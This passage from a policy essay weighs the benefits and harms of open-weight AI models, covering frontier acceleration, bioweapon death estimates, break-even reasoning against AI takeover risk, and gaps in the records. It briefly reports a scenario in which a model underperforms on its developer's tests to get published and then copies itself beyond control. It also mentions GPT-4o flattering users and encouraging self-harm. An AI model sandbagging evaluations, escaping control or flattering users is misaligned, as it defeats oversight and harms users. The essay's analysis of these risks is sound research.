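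These figures rule out a collapse in closed labs' business up to the summer of 2026, but the labs might have earned and spent more without open competitors. The figures also end within weeks of K3's release, and companies commit to data centres long before the centres open, so any spending cuts caused by the open models of 2026 might not appear until 2027 or later.

### What a causal test would need

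The closest thing to a causal study so far is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which compared interest rates on US government bonds before and after 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. The rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When Björkegren shuffled the open and closed labels at random, he rarely got a difference between the two groups that large. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones.

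Investors apparently expect open and closed releases to have different effects, but it isn't clear what those effects are. Interest rates could rise because people expect faster growth, because many firms borrow to build their own systems, or because a catastrophe seems more likely, which makes saving for the distant future less worthwhile. Björkegren also has to assume that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves bond prices. He also found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus changed their expected date for artificial general intelligence by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so they evidently didn't think open releases sped up AI more than closed ones did.

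A study of acceleration itself would need a measure of pace, such as the points that the best closed models gain each month on a fixed set of private tests. It would also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because every leading lab sees the same open releases at the same time. One option is to compare fields. If a strong open model for coding appears but there is none for video, a researcher could calculate:

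effect = change in closed models' pace in coding − change in their pace in video

If closed models' progress rose from 1.0 to 1.5 points a month in coding and from 1.0 to 1.3 in video after the release of an open coding model, the estimated effect of the release would be the difference between the two increases, or 0.2 points a month. This estimate would be too low if labs also sped up work on their video models in response, or used what they learned from the open coding model to improve their video models.

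The other requirement is a release whose date had nothing to do with competitors' plans. Labs time their launches partly by watching one another, so an open release and a closed one may come close together because both companies were racing to be first. The LLaMA leak is one of the few accidental releases. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights on 3 March, which no competitor could have planned around. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days later, but had finished training it months before. The leak's effects would have appeared over the following year or more, mixed with those of everything else that happened in AI, and one accident isn't enough to separate them.

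Researchers could test the spread of methods more directly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* proposes giving some developers published scripts and evaluation tools, withholding them from others, and having both groups adapt the same model. The difference in cost would show how much the published material helps. A similar experiment with model weights could measure how much faster a lagging lab catches up, but it could not show whether OpenAI hurries because it fears that rivals will catch up.

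A modest effect would be hard to detect even in a well-designed study. If open releases had brought the frontier forward by one month over a year, that would matter to anyone who thinks safety research is short of time. But at OpenAI's pace between o1 and GPT-5, one month of progress is about 1.2 points on Epoch AI's index, which is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates. Its 90% range for the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 is 7 to 11 points, and its range for GPT-5.5's score alone is 155 to 166. Switching to Epoch's stricter rule also changes the lag by two months.

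The differences between individual releases are just as large. Raschka's five lags average 107 days, with a standard deviation of 46 days. If other releases vary as much, a researcher would need about 37 major releases before an event and 37 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-day change in the average lag. Even then, the change could come from closed labs speeding up or open developers slowing down.

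## Expert estimates: attempts to put numbers on both sides

An overall verdict on open-weight models requires guessing at effects that nobody can measure. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his guesses about both the harms and the benefits in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He expected that open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year. He thought releasing them would probably still do more good than harm, because they would also help people prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and could kill most or all of humanity.

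### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

The figure is an average over possible futures. In most years nobody would die this way, but there would be a small chance of an attack that started a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He compares a world where developers publish the weights of such models with one where nobody does and closed models have good safeguards.

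His numbers don't quite fit together. Dividing the expected deaths by the deaths in one pandemic gives the added chance of a pandemic each year:

100,000 ÷ 30 million = 0.33%

Greenblatt puts that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths a year, or higher if the average pandemic killed 100 million people. He says that a few attacks could be far worse than the rest and that one attack might inspire others, both of which would raise the average, but he doesn't show the calculation.

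One reader objected that few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. The security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for cheap ways to cause enormous damage and got plenty of ideas, yet terrorists haven't carried out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially and said his estimate allowed for it. But he doubted that people seeking mass casualties were rare enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts. He also feared that heavy news coverage of an early incident could inspire imitators, as it has with mass shootings in the United States.

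Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, which puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the everyday benefits of open weights are that large. The price records support him so far. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, about a quarter of his lower bound. Use has grown a great deal since then, so the possible savings may now be larger, but customers would have kept some of them if the same models had been available only as a service.

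The death toll also depends on defences. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data would cut the risk to a half or a third. He thinks companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from models at this level by checking customers' identities and screening their orders.

### The figure for gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that doing so would cause about 2,000 more deaths than withholding the model. He tentatively supported the release anyway, though those deaths made him reluctant to endorse it.

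Part of the drop from 100,000 to 2,000 comes from doubt about the model's ability. Greenblatt gave gpt-oss about a 25% chance of having reached OpenAI's "High" danger threshold for weapons, which alone would lower the estimate only to 25,000. The rest presumably comes from the choice of counterfactual. If OpenAI alone had held back, an attacker could have used another developer's open model, and Greenblatt said the toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if its rivals were always at least as careful. The estimate for one release can therefore be small even if open release as a whole causes many deaths.

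Some readers thought the estimate of 2,000 was much too high. One argued that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it was far less capable than its scores on public tests suggested. Another, who had worked in a biology laboratory, said that tests like these don't measure the manual skill the work requires. Later uplift trials supported this point.

### What forecasting panels expect

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the biological risk more systematically. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, on the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language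 models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, so by the participants' own reasoning the higher figure already applied when the study came out.

One question in the study did involve open weights. Assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts put the yearly risk at 1.25%. They lowered it to 0.4% if DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders, and frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The experts judged these measures together, so we can't tell how much of the drop they would credit to closed weights. It might be very little if Greenblatt is right about screening.

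Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built up an estimate from six quantities:

- how many people have a relevant background
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, an increase of 12,000, or about $100 billion in damage. Eleven reviewers put the total at 8,000. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti's figure rose to 50,000.

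In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report estimates from a later panel of 77 experts and superforecasters. The panel's median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

| Estimate | What AI can do | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Added deaths a year |
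|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open models significantly help amateurs | Rises by 0.33 points (implied) | 100,000 |
| Righetti | 10% more graduates can make a virus, with help planning the attack | 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI matches top virologists at troubleshooting | 0.3% to 1.5% | – |
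| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | AI makes novices five times as successful in the laboratory | 0.3% to 0.7% | – |

Greenblatt expects a smaller rise in the chance of an epidemic than Righetti does, but expects an epidemic to kill 30 million people rather than about 2.5 million. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 total deaths a year is within Righetti's 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The estimates aren't fully independent, because Righetti also worked on the 2025 forecasting study. All of them except Greenblatt's are about AI in general. They apply best to open models if closed models' safeguards work well, because almost all of the added risk would then come from models without safeguards.

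The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which gives a rare check on their judgement. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

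So specialists underestimated how soon models would score well on a written test, and overestimated how soon they would help people in a laboratory. Greenblatt published his estimate before the trial's result, which is a reason to think it was too high for the models of mid-2025, but a weaker reason to discount the risk from the open models of late 2026.

### The break-even calculation

Greenblatt weighs the deaths against a reduction in the risk of AI takeover. He thinks open weights would reduce that risk partly by enabling safety research outside the AI companies. Open models also make people more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks would help against takeover and other dangers, such as a group using AI to stage a coup. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, from takeover and other causes.

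He says openly that he hasn't fully justified the claim that open models reduce these risks by enough. But the reduction he needs is tiny. With 8 billion people alive, the deaths from open models equal a yearly chance of everyone dying of:

100,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125%

If a year of open releases reduces the chance that everyone dies by more than this, it prevents more deaths than it causes. On his own figure of 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would offset the 100,000. If someone expected AI to kill only 1% of humanity, open models would need to prevent one in 800 of those deaths, which is still a small share. With Righetti's 12,000 deaths in place of 100,000, the break-even reduction in the chance that everyone dies falls to about 1 in 670,000.

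Suppose safety research on open models cuts the risk by 1 in 80,000. If the same releases also raise the risk by 1 in 80,000, by making the AI race faster or less careful, the benefit disappears and the 100,000 deaths remain.

To see how little acceleration that might take, suppose that every month of lost preparation time raised the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. This number is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Speeding up the frontier by about nine hours would then be enough:

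0.00125 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0125 months, or about 9 hours

No existing method could detect a 30-day change in how far open models trail closed ones, because researchers would need data from dozens of major releases. The chance of human extinction is even harder to measure, because there are no past cases to count. People who estimate it tend to give round numbers like 10% or 30%.

Several people who have thought about acceleration expect it to be small. In *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, an online discussion, one commenter judged that publishing the weights of Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok had done little to bring advanced AI closer. The releases might have increased excitement and investment, but the commenter thought such effects were small and wasn't sure whether they sped AI up or slowed it down. That reading of the evidence seems sensible, but it doesn't help with the break-even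 calculation, because an effect can be small by ordinary standards and still be many times larger than 1 in 80,000.

Greenblatt says open models speed up AI progress by helping researchers outside the leading companies make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad overall. He also suggests, more speculatively, that they could slow progress by reducing the leading companies' revenue and so their investment. He gives no number for either effect, and his conclusion that release is worthwhile depends on these effects being smaller than the gain from safety research. That gain is uncertain too, because safety researchers seem to have made little use of the largest open models so far.

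### When Greenblatt would change his mind

Greenblatt didn't want people to campaign for such releases, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advised people who mainly fear a takeover not to campaign against the releases, since he thought they were probably good on balance and opposing them would have significant political downsides. One reader disagreed, and thought some people should call the releases a terrible idea in advance so that others would trust them after something went wrong.

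His view applies only to a limited range of ability. He thinks open release would probably become harmful once a model could:

- speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast
- copy itself and keep itself running without human help

He is less certain about a model that could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he expects such a model to be much more dangerous. He would also oppose a release that revealed an important technical advance unknown to the leading competitors. AI agents already do some alignment research at Anthropic, and open models are only months behind, so his condition about AI research may be close to being met.

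AI companies could also reduce the benefit of openness, without any change in the models, by giving safety researchers better access to closed ones. Greenblatt would no longer think the deaths worth accepting if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently. But he might accept much more capable open models if researchers had basically solved the problem of AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

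A policy based on capability limits only works if tests reveal what a model can do. One reader described what they thought was the most likely way for open release to lead to extinction. A model would deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, the developer would publish it as a result, and it would then copy itself beyond anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. A closed model could deceive its developer in the same way, but the developer could still switch it off.

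*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a firmer position. It accepts that open weights have clear benefits and can help safety research, and it calls for weighing costs and benefits carefully. But it argues that releasing a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, since inexpert attackers could use it to make catastrophic biological weapons. It doesn't estimate the value of the lost research, so it doesn't refute Greenblatt's calculation. Withholding such models may still be the better rule for a company that doesn't trust its own estimates of such small probabilities.

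### What AI researchers and the public think

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at 30%, but few AI researchers name that kind of risk as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe, when asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Almost 11% named malicious use, which open weights may make easier, and about 4% named the concentration of power, which open weights may reduce. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

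These answers don't show how likely the researchers think a takeover is. Someone could put the chance at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The survey had a response rate of 7.6%, and its answers are more than two years old. Even a researcher who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could accept Greenblatt's reasoning, because the break-even point is so low, but would have less reason to think that safety research on open models is worth many lives.

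In September 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American advocacy group, commissioned a survey that asked voters a more direct question. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed making powerful models open source and 23% supported it. About 30% took neither side. The subject was also unfamiliar, and the poll was taken before most of the important open releases.

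In June 2026, the group asked 1,007 likely voters how the government should review advanced models. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% wanted a mandatory safety review before release and 22% wanted a voluntary one, and Democrats and Republicans answered similarly. The question didn't distinguish open models from closed ones, so the result supports Amodei's call for testing all capable models more strongly than it supports a special rule for open weights. Several of the group's questions mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, but none of the questions quoted here mentioned cheaper software or independent research. Neither poll measured how voters would weigh those benefits against the risks.

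### Official judgements

Governments have mostly avoided judging whether open-weight models do more good than harm. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to restrict the models or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. Six months later, the first *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement on judging openness by its marginal risk, but left open whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

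The 2026 edition comes closer to an answer. Bengio and colleagues, advised by a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, say that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk people will tolerate. This is easy to accept, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's case of a dangerous model that might still be worth releasing.

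Official concern about that case has grown since then. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that leading developers and the British and American AI institutes now consider a major AI-enabled terrorist attack a credible possibility. "Credible" is compatible with Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths a year, Greenblatt's 100,000, and figures well outside that range.

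In their November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, cited the 2026 edition's judgement but left out the condition that the models aren't dangerous. The framework is about frontier models, which are the least likely to meet that condition and which Z.ai publishes. The two organisations do advise developers to be more cautious about the abilities of open models than of closed ones.

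They omitted loss of control and risks to society as a whole because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. They describe the evidence fairly, but that is a poor reason to leave out the risk of takeover. A change of 1 in 80,000 in that risk could decide whether open release saves lives, and a change that small would never produce substantial evidence.

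## Which harms and benefits are hard to count, and why

Many of the effects people care about most, including the speed of the AI race, the cost of fraud and the spread of power, don't appear in any record. CSET observed that when the effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to quantify, people lean on whichever benefits or risks they already prioritise. It helps to know why an effect is missing, because better records would fill only some of the gaps. They could show how much fraud involves open models, but not how fast AI would have advanced without those models.

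### No view of the world without open models

Whether open-weight models have sped up the race between AI labs is hard to measure because nobody can observe the years since 2023 without these models. Every leading lab saw the same releases, so there is no unexposed lab to compare them with. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from the US government's 2024 review, concluded that the models' marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with a perfect forecast of what models can do.

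Epoch AI's scores allow a very rough range for how DeepSeek's release of R1 affected OpenAI's pace. OpenAI took eight months to get from o1 to GPT-5, starting shortly before that release. At its average pace over the previous 18 months, the same progress would have taken 9.4 months. At its faster pace over the last seven of those months, it would have taken 5.5. If R1 explained the whole difference, it either sped OpenAI up by about 1.4 months or delayed it by about 2.5. The true effect could fall outside this range, because other factors could have hidden a larger effect in either direction.

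### Use that nobody sees

Fraudsters and stalkers who run a model at home leave almost no evidence to count. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where residents were asked about burglaries and nobody reported one. Burglary must be rare in the city where 99% of residents answered, but it could be common in the one where only 10% did. The evidence on private use of open models is much closer to that from the second city, so a lack of reported harm doesn't show that harm is rare.

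Victims' reports can at least set an upper limit on the number of reported cases that involve open models. In the first half of 2026, children sent Report Remove 420 reports of suspected fake images. Open models can't account for more than those, and probably account for fewer, but this limit doesn't cover unreported cases. Similarly, fraud losses due to open models can't exceed total losses from all scams, but that limit is too high to be very useful.

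### Small harms with many causes

Some harms are too small for any one person to report. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a billion people each lose a minute a week to checking suspicious messages and wondering whether pictures are real:

1 billion × 1 minute × 52 weeks ÷ 60 = 867 million hours a year

At $10 an hour, that time is worth about $8.7 billion. If open models caused 1% of the loss, their share would be $87 million, but only 0.6 seconds a week per person. A survey might detect the full minute but not the 0.6 seconds, so it would again give only an upper limit on the open models' share.

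Loss of trust in images is even harder to count, because the harm includes people disbelieving real pictures. The police or an employer may dismiss a genuine photograph of an assault as a fake. Closed models such as Grok also reduce trust, so some of this loss would have happened even if nobody had published a model's weights.

### Rare and enormous events

Nobody has publicly attributed a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025, reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, and in October 2026 the Belfer Center still described the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event. Defenders of open models sometimes treat this record as evidence that the danger is small.

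The record is far too short for that. Suppose attacks occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to open models up to 5 December 2026, using three possible dates for when they became capable enough to matter.

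| Start of the record | Years without an attack | Upper limit on attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3's weights, July 2026 | 0.36 | 8 |

Even the longest record can't rule out a rate of 0.8 attacks a year, which would mean a 55% chance of at least one attack in any given year. No forecaster discussed so far puts the danger anywhere near that high. This upper limit is high only because the record is short, and it is higher still when the record starts with the models that worry people most.

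The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave two estimates of the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and a higher one of 1.5%. Ruling out the lower rate would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic, and ruling out the higher rate would take 200. The chance of no such epidemic since March 2023 would be 98.9% at the lower rate and 94.5% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now favor the lower one by about 51 to 49.

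The calculation also assumes a steady rate, but models have improved a lot since 2023, so most of the years without a known attack are evidence only about systems that could have given an attacker little help. And it assumes that people would recognise an attack. They would notice an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, but they might not learn that somebody had caused it, let alone which model that person had used.

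Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long. Researchers can address the last two questions by enrolling thousands of people in a drug trial, but they have only one world to observe when the harm is a pandemic.

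Counting attempts at misuse would be more informative than waiting for a disaster, but nobody can keep such a count for open models that people run at home. By contrast, Anthropic reported on 10 September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gives the number of cases as five. Five is a small count, but it puts the underlying rate of detected cases between about 1.6 and 12 over the same period, whereas a count of zero would give only an upper limit. None of the five cases shows that anyone was building a weapon, since the research could have had a lawful purpose.

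Researchers can also build an estimate from parts they can study separately, as Righetti did, but it will leave out attacks that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event they haven't identified. It proposes writing detailed scenarios first, then estimating their likelihood and cost much as an insurer would.

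### Harms that come late or can't be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and that the company couldn't have recalled.

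A count made soon after an open model's release misses much of the harm, because people can keep using the model for years. Imagine a faulty model that does $1 million of damage a month. If it is closed and the developer notices the fault and withdraws it after three months, the total is $3 million. If it is open and people use it for three years, the total is $36 million, but a count after one year would include only $12 million.

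The harm that a release adds is limited if other developers keep publishing. Once somebody else releases an equally harmful model, the old copies no longer make much difference, so a release six months ahead of its rivals adds about six months of harm. This limit doesn't apply when the comparison is with a world without open models. It also doesn't apply to a victim like Olivia, because the models trained on images of her do the same harm however many other models exist.

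Some benefits are just as slow to appear. A student who learns interpretability on a small open model in 2026 may make a useful discovery in 2032, and nobody will trace it back to the model's release.

### Harms that appear as defenders' costs

When defenders respond well to a new threat, the number of successful attacks may not change at all. The harm then appears in what they spend:

added harm = added losses from attacks + added cost of defence

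A hypothetical bank loses $10 million a year to fraud and spends $5 million on preventing it. Criminals start using open models, the bank raises its spending to $9 million, and its losses stay at $10 million. A measure of fraud losses would show no change, though the bank is $4 million a year worse off. Other precautions never appear in a budget. A school might take its pupils' photographs off its website because anyone could use them to make a deepfake.

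Lambert saw the strain on emergency security teams in October 2026 as a sign that the system was working. He may have been right, but the teams' overtime was still a cost. The rise in total security spending is an upper limit on this cost, but a loose one, because companies also have to respond to closed models and human attackers. Some of the spending also has lasting benefits, because fixing an old flaw protects users from anyone who might have found it, with or without AI.

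### Benefits without a price

Dispersed power may be the largest uncounted benefit. Elizabeth Seger considers it the clearest argument for open models. She also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, which lists decentralisation among the main benefits, as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The reasoning is that if a few companies own all the advanced AI, they and the governments with power over them can decide who uses it, for what and at what price. They can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights from using the model.

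Market shares are the best data available on whether open models have dispersed power over AI, and they are mixed. On Vercel's AI Gateway, closed models processed 64% of tokens in July 2026 but received more than 91% of the spending. Publishing a model doesn't give people the chips needed to run it, and a few Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. So power over the use of AI has dispersed more than power over its development.

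Market shares also don't measure most of the benefit Seger has in mind, which works like insurance. It matters in the unusual case where somebody tries to abuse a near-monopoly on advanced AI, so we can learn little about its value from a few years without such an attempt. The net effect could even be harmful, since the authoritarian governments that Amodei fears can also use open weights.

National independence is easier to price, at least in part. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 lasted 19 days. Suppose the businesses and public bodies of another country get $2 billion of value a year from a foreign provider's models and lose all access for that long:

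$2 billion × 19 ÷ 365 = $104 million

The loss would be smaller if they could switch to another closed model. If such a cut-off had a 10% chance of happening each year, a local copy of an equally good model would be worth about $10 million a year as insurance. A permanent cut-off would cost far more, and a government might pay a lot just to be free of the threat. CSET notes that open models help a country's rivals as well as its friends. When one country becomes more independent, another loses leverage over it, so part of this benefit cancels out in a worldwide total.

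GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. *Beyond the Binary* cites this growth as a sign that participation has spread. It is weak evidence of independence, because a project with public code may still depend on a closed model.

The other indirect benefit Greenblatt describes is that open models make people more aware of what AI can do. Closed models dominate everyday chatbot use, so open weights probably raise awareness mostly by letting researchers and journalists test a model without asking its developer. Pollsters could ask the same questions before and after a major release, but a typical poll of 1,000 people would miss a shift of one or two percentage points. Greater awareness also isn't always a benefit. R1 showed the public how capable Chinese models had become,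 which could lead some officials to want more caution and others to want to race faster.

### How omissions distort the total

Leaving an effect out of the total has the same result as setting it to zero:

true net benefit = counted net benefit + uncounted benefits − uncounted harms

Leaving out the indirect effects distorts the total unless the uncounted benefits and harms happen to be equal, which is unlikely. A total that counts only savings and known crimes understates the value of open models if the benefit of dispersing power outweighs the uncounted harms, and overstates it if a faster AI race or the risk of a pandemic matters more. Nobody knows which is the case, so such a total can't be called cautious in either direction.

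Applying different standards of evidence to harms and benefits adds a more predictable bias. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out loss of control and society-wide risks for lack of evidence, but it lists the diffusion of power and decentralised governance as benefits without quantifying either. Critics make the opposite mistake when they accept a forecast of pandemic deaths but won't count the diffusion of power as a benefit until it is measured. It would be fairer to include both the uncertain harms and the uncertain benefits with wide ranges, or to leave both out and say so.

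### What better records could show

Four kinds of record would fill some of the gaps.

| Record | What it could reveal | Cost in privacy | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from hosting companies | Which models people download or rent, and how much | Low for totals, high if hosts read requests | Use on private machines |
| Incident databases | New forms of misuse | Reports may identify victims or suspects | How common each form is |
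| Victim surveys | How many people suffer each harm | Intrusive questions about money and sexual images | Which model the offender used |
| Tracing of outputs | Which model made an image or text | A hidden mark could identify the user | Anything from which somebody has removed the mark |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies hosting models for download or use publish periodic reports on how many people use those models. Developers disclose little about usage. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about a model's effects after release was 15%, the lowest of any area.

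Usage totals by model and industry would reveal very little about individuals. Bommasani and colleagues think privacy becomes a concern mainly when disclosures include detailed usage data, but an investigator would need that data to distinguish requests made for fraud from requests made for fiction. The largest models are hard to run at home, so host reports would cover their use fairly well and miss more use of the small models that ordinary fraudsters can run. If hosts began reading requests, some offenders would move to their own machines, which would reduce recorded misuse without reducing crime.

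Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily, as in some existing systems for cybersecurity. Compulsory reporting would produce very little for open models, because their developers don't see how people use them. Voluntary reporting would miss cases too. People often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it, and the OECD's incident monitor relies mostly on the press. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that guidance for drug companies advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Similarly, an AI incident database could alert investigators to a new type of scam, but they couldn't tell from ten reports whether it had ten victims or 10,000. Handling reports is also expensive. Estimates for America's compulsory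 system for cyberattacks run to billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits probably far exceed that.

Surveys of the public avoid the reporting problem by asking people directly, but they have to be large. If none of 1,000 adults said they had been the victim of a sexual deepfake, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3% by the rule of three, or 150,000 victims in a country with 50 million adults. Surveys also miss people who don't know such images of them exist, and researchers can't easily ask children these questions.

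Tracing outputs to the models that produced them could help show how much of the harm comes from open models. A closed provider can add a watermark or other label to everything its service produces. Somebody who runs an open model can leave the label out, or remove one built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Analysts can still study an image for signs of the model that made it, but they will tend to trace careless offenders, so the number of images traced to open models is a minimum. A label that identifies only the model has little effect on users' privacy, but one that also identifies the user could help a government find a dissident as easily as a blackmailer.

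Police could better estimate how often fraudsters use open-weight language models by searching computers they have already seized. If they took a random sample of 400 from convicted fraudsters and found no models, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of such computers had one. If they found models on 80, a fifth of the sample, they could look for signs of how the fraudsters had used them. The sample would exclude fraudsters who were never caught, and police would need legal limits on what they could keep, because searching a computer for a model exposes everything else on it. The sample would also cover only one country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the risks of open-weight models an area of mutual interest between countries because the models spread across borders, and the records needed to study their use are also spread across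 countries.

None of these records would help much with rare catastrophes. For those, NTIA suggested watching "leading indicators", such as what the best closed models can do, because open models are likely to match them within months or years. On hacking tests, open models now lag by four to seven months, so today's closed models give some indication of what open models will soon be able to do, though not of who will misuse them.

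## Ethical arguments about harms that are shared, replaceable or unknown

Better records would show the effects of open-weight models, but not whether a developer was right to publish one. A company can accept every figure about fraud and still argue that the harm isn't its fault because a rival would have released a similar model anyway. Philosophers were examining excuses like this decades before large language models existed.

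### "If we don't release it, someone else will"

The argument has three premises:

1. If we withhold this model, another developer will release one that is just as dangerous.
2. The same harm will therefore happen whatever we do.
3. An act can be wrong because of its effects only if those effects would not have happened without it.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly says that another applicant would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody else would do the killing. Few people would accept it from the killer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard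 to refute.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, for a reason Glover credits to David Lyons. A full description of the act has to include the fact that somebody else would otherwise do it. If everyone in that position goes ahead, the outcome is again no different.

Glover replies that other things change. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, and the refusal may affect what colleagues think of weapons research. Some of these side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people selling a falling currency make others want to sell. Open releases seem to have started a spiral, since DeepSeek R1's success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their models. A developer that defends its release by saying others will publish anyway may be helping to cause those other releases. But Glover admits that side effects won't always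 be enough. An obscure scientist with a family to support and no other offers might change nothing by refusing, and a small AI developer could be in the same position.

The first premise is also less certain than it sounds. Imagine ten labs with similar models, each with an independent 10% chance of publishing. From the point of view of any one lab, the chance that at least one of the other nine will publish is:

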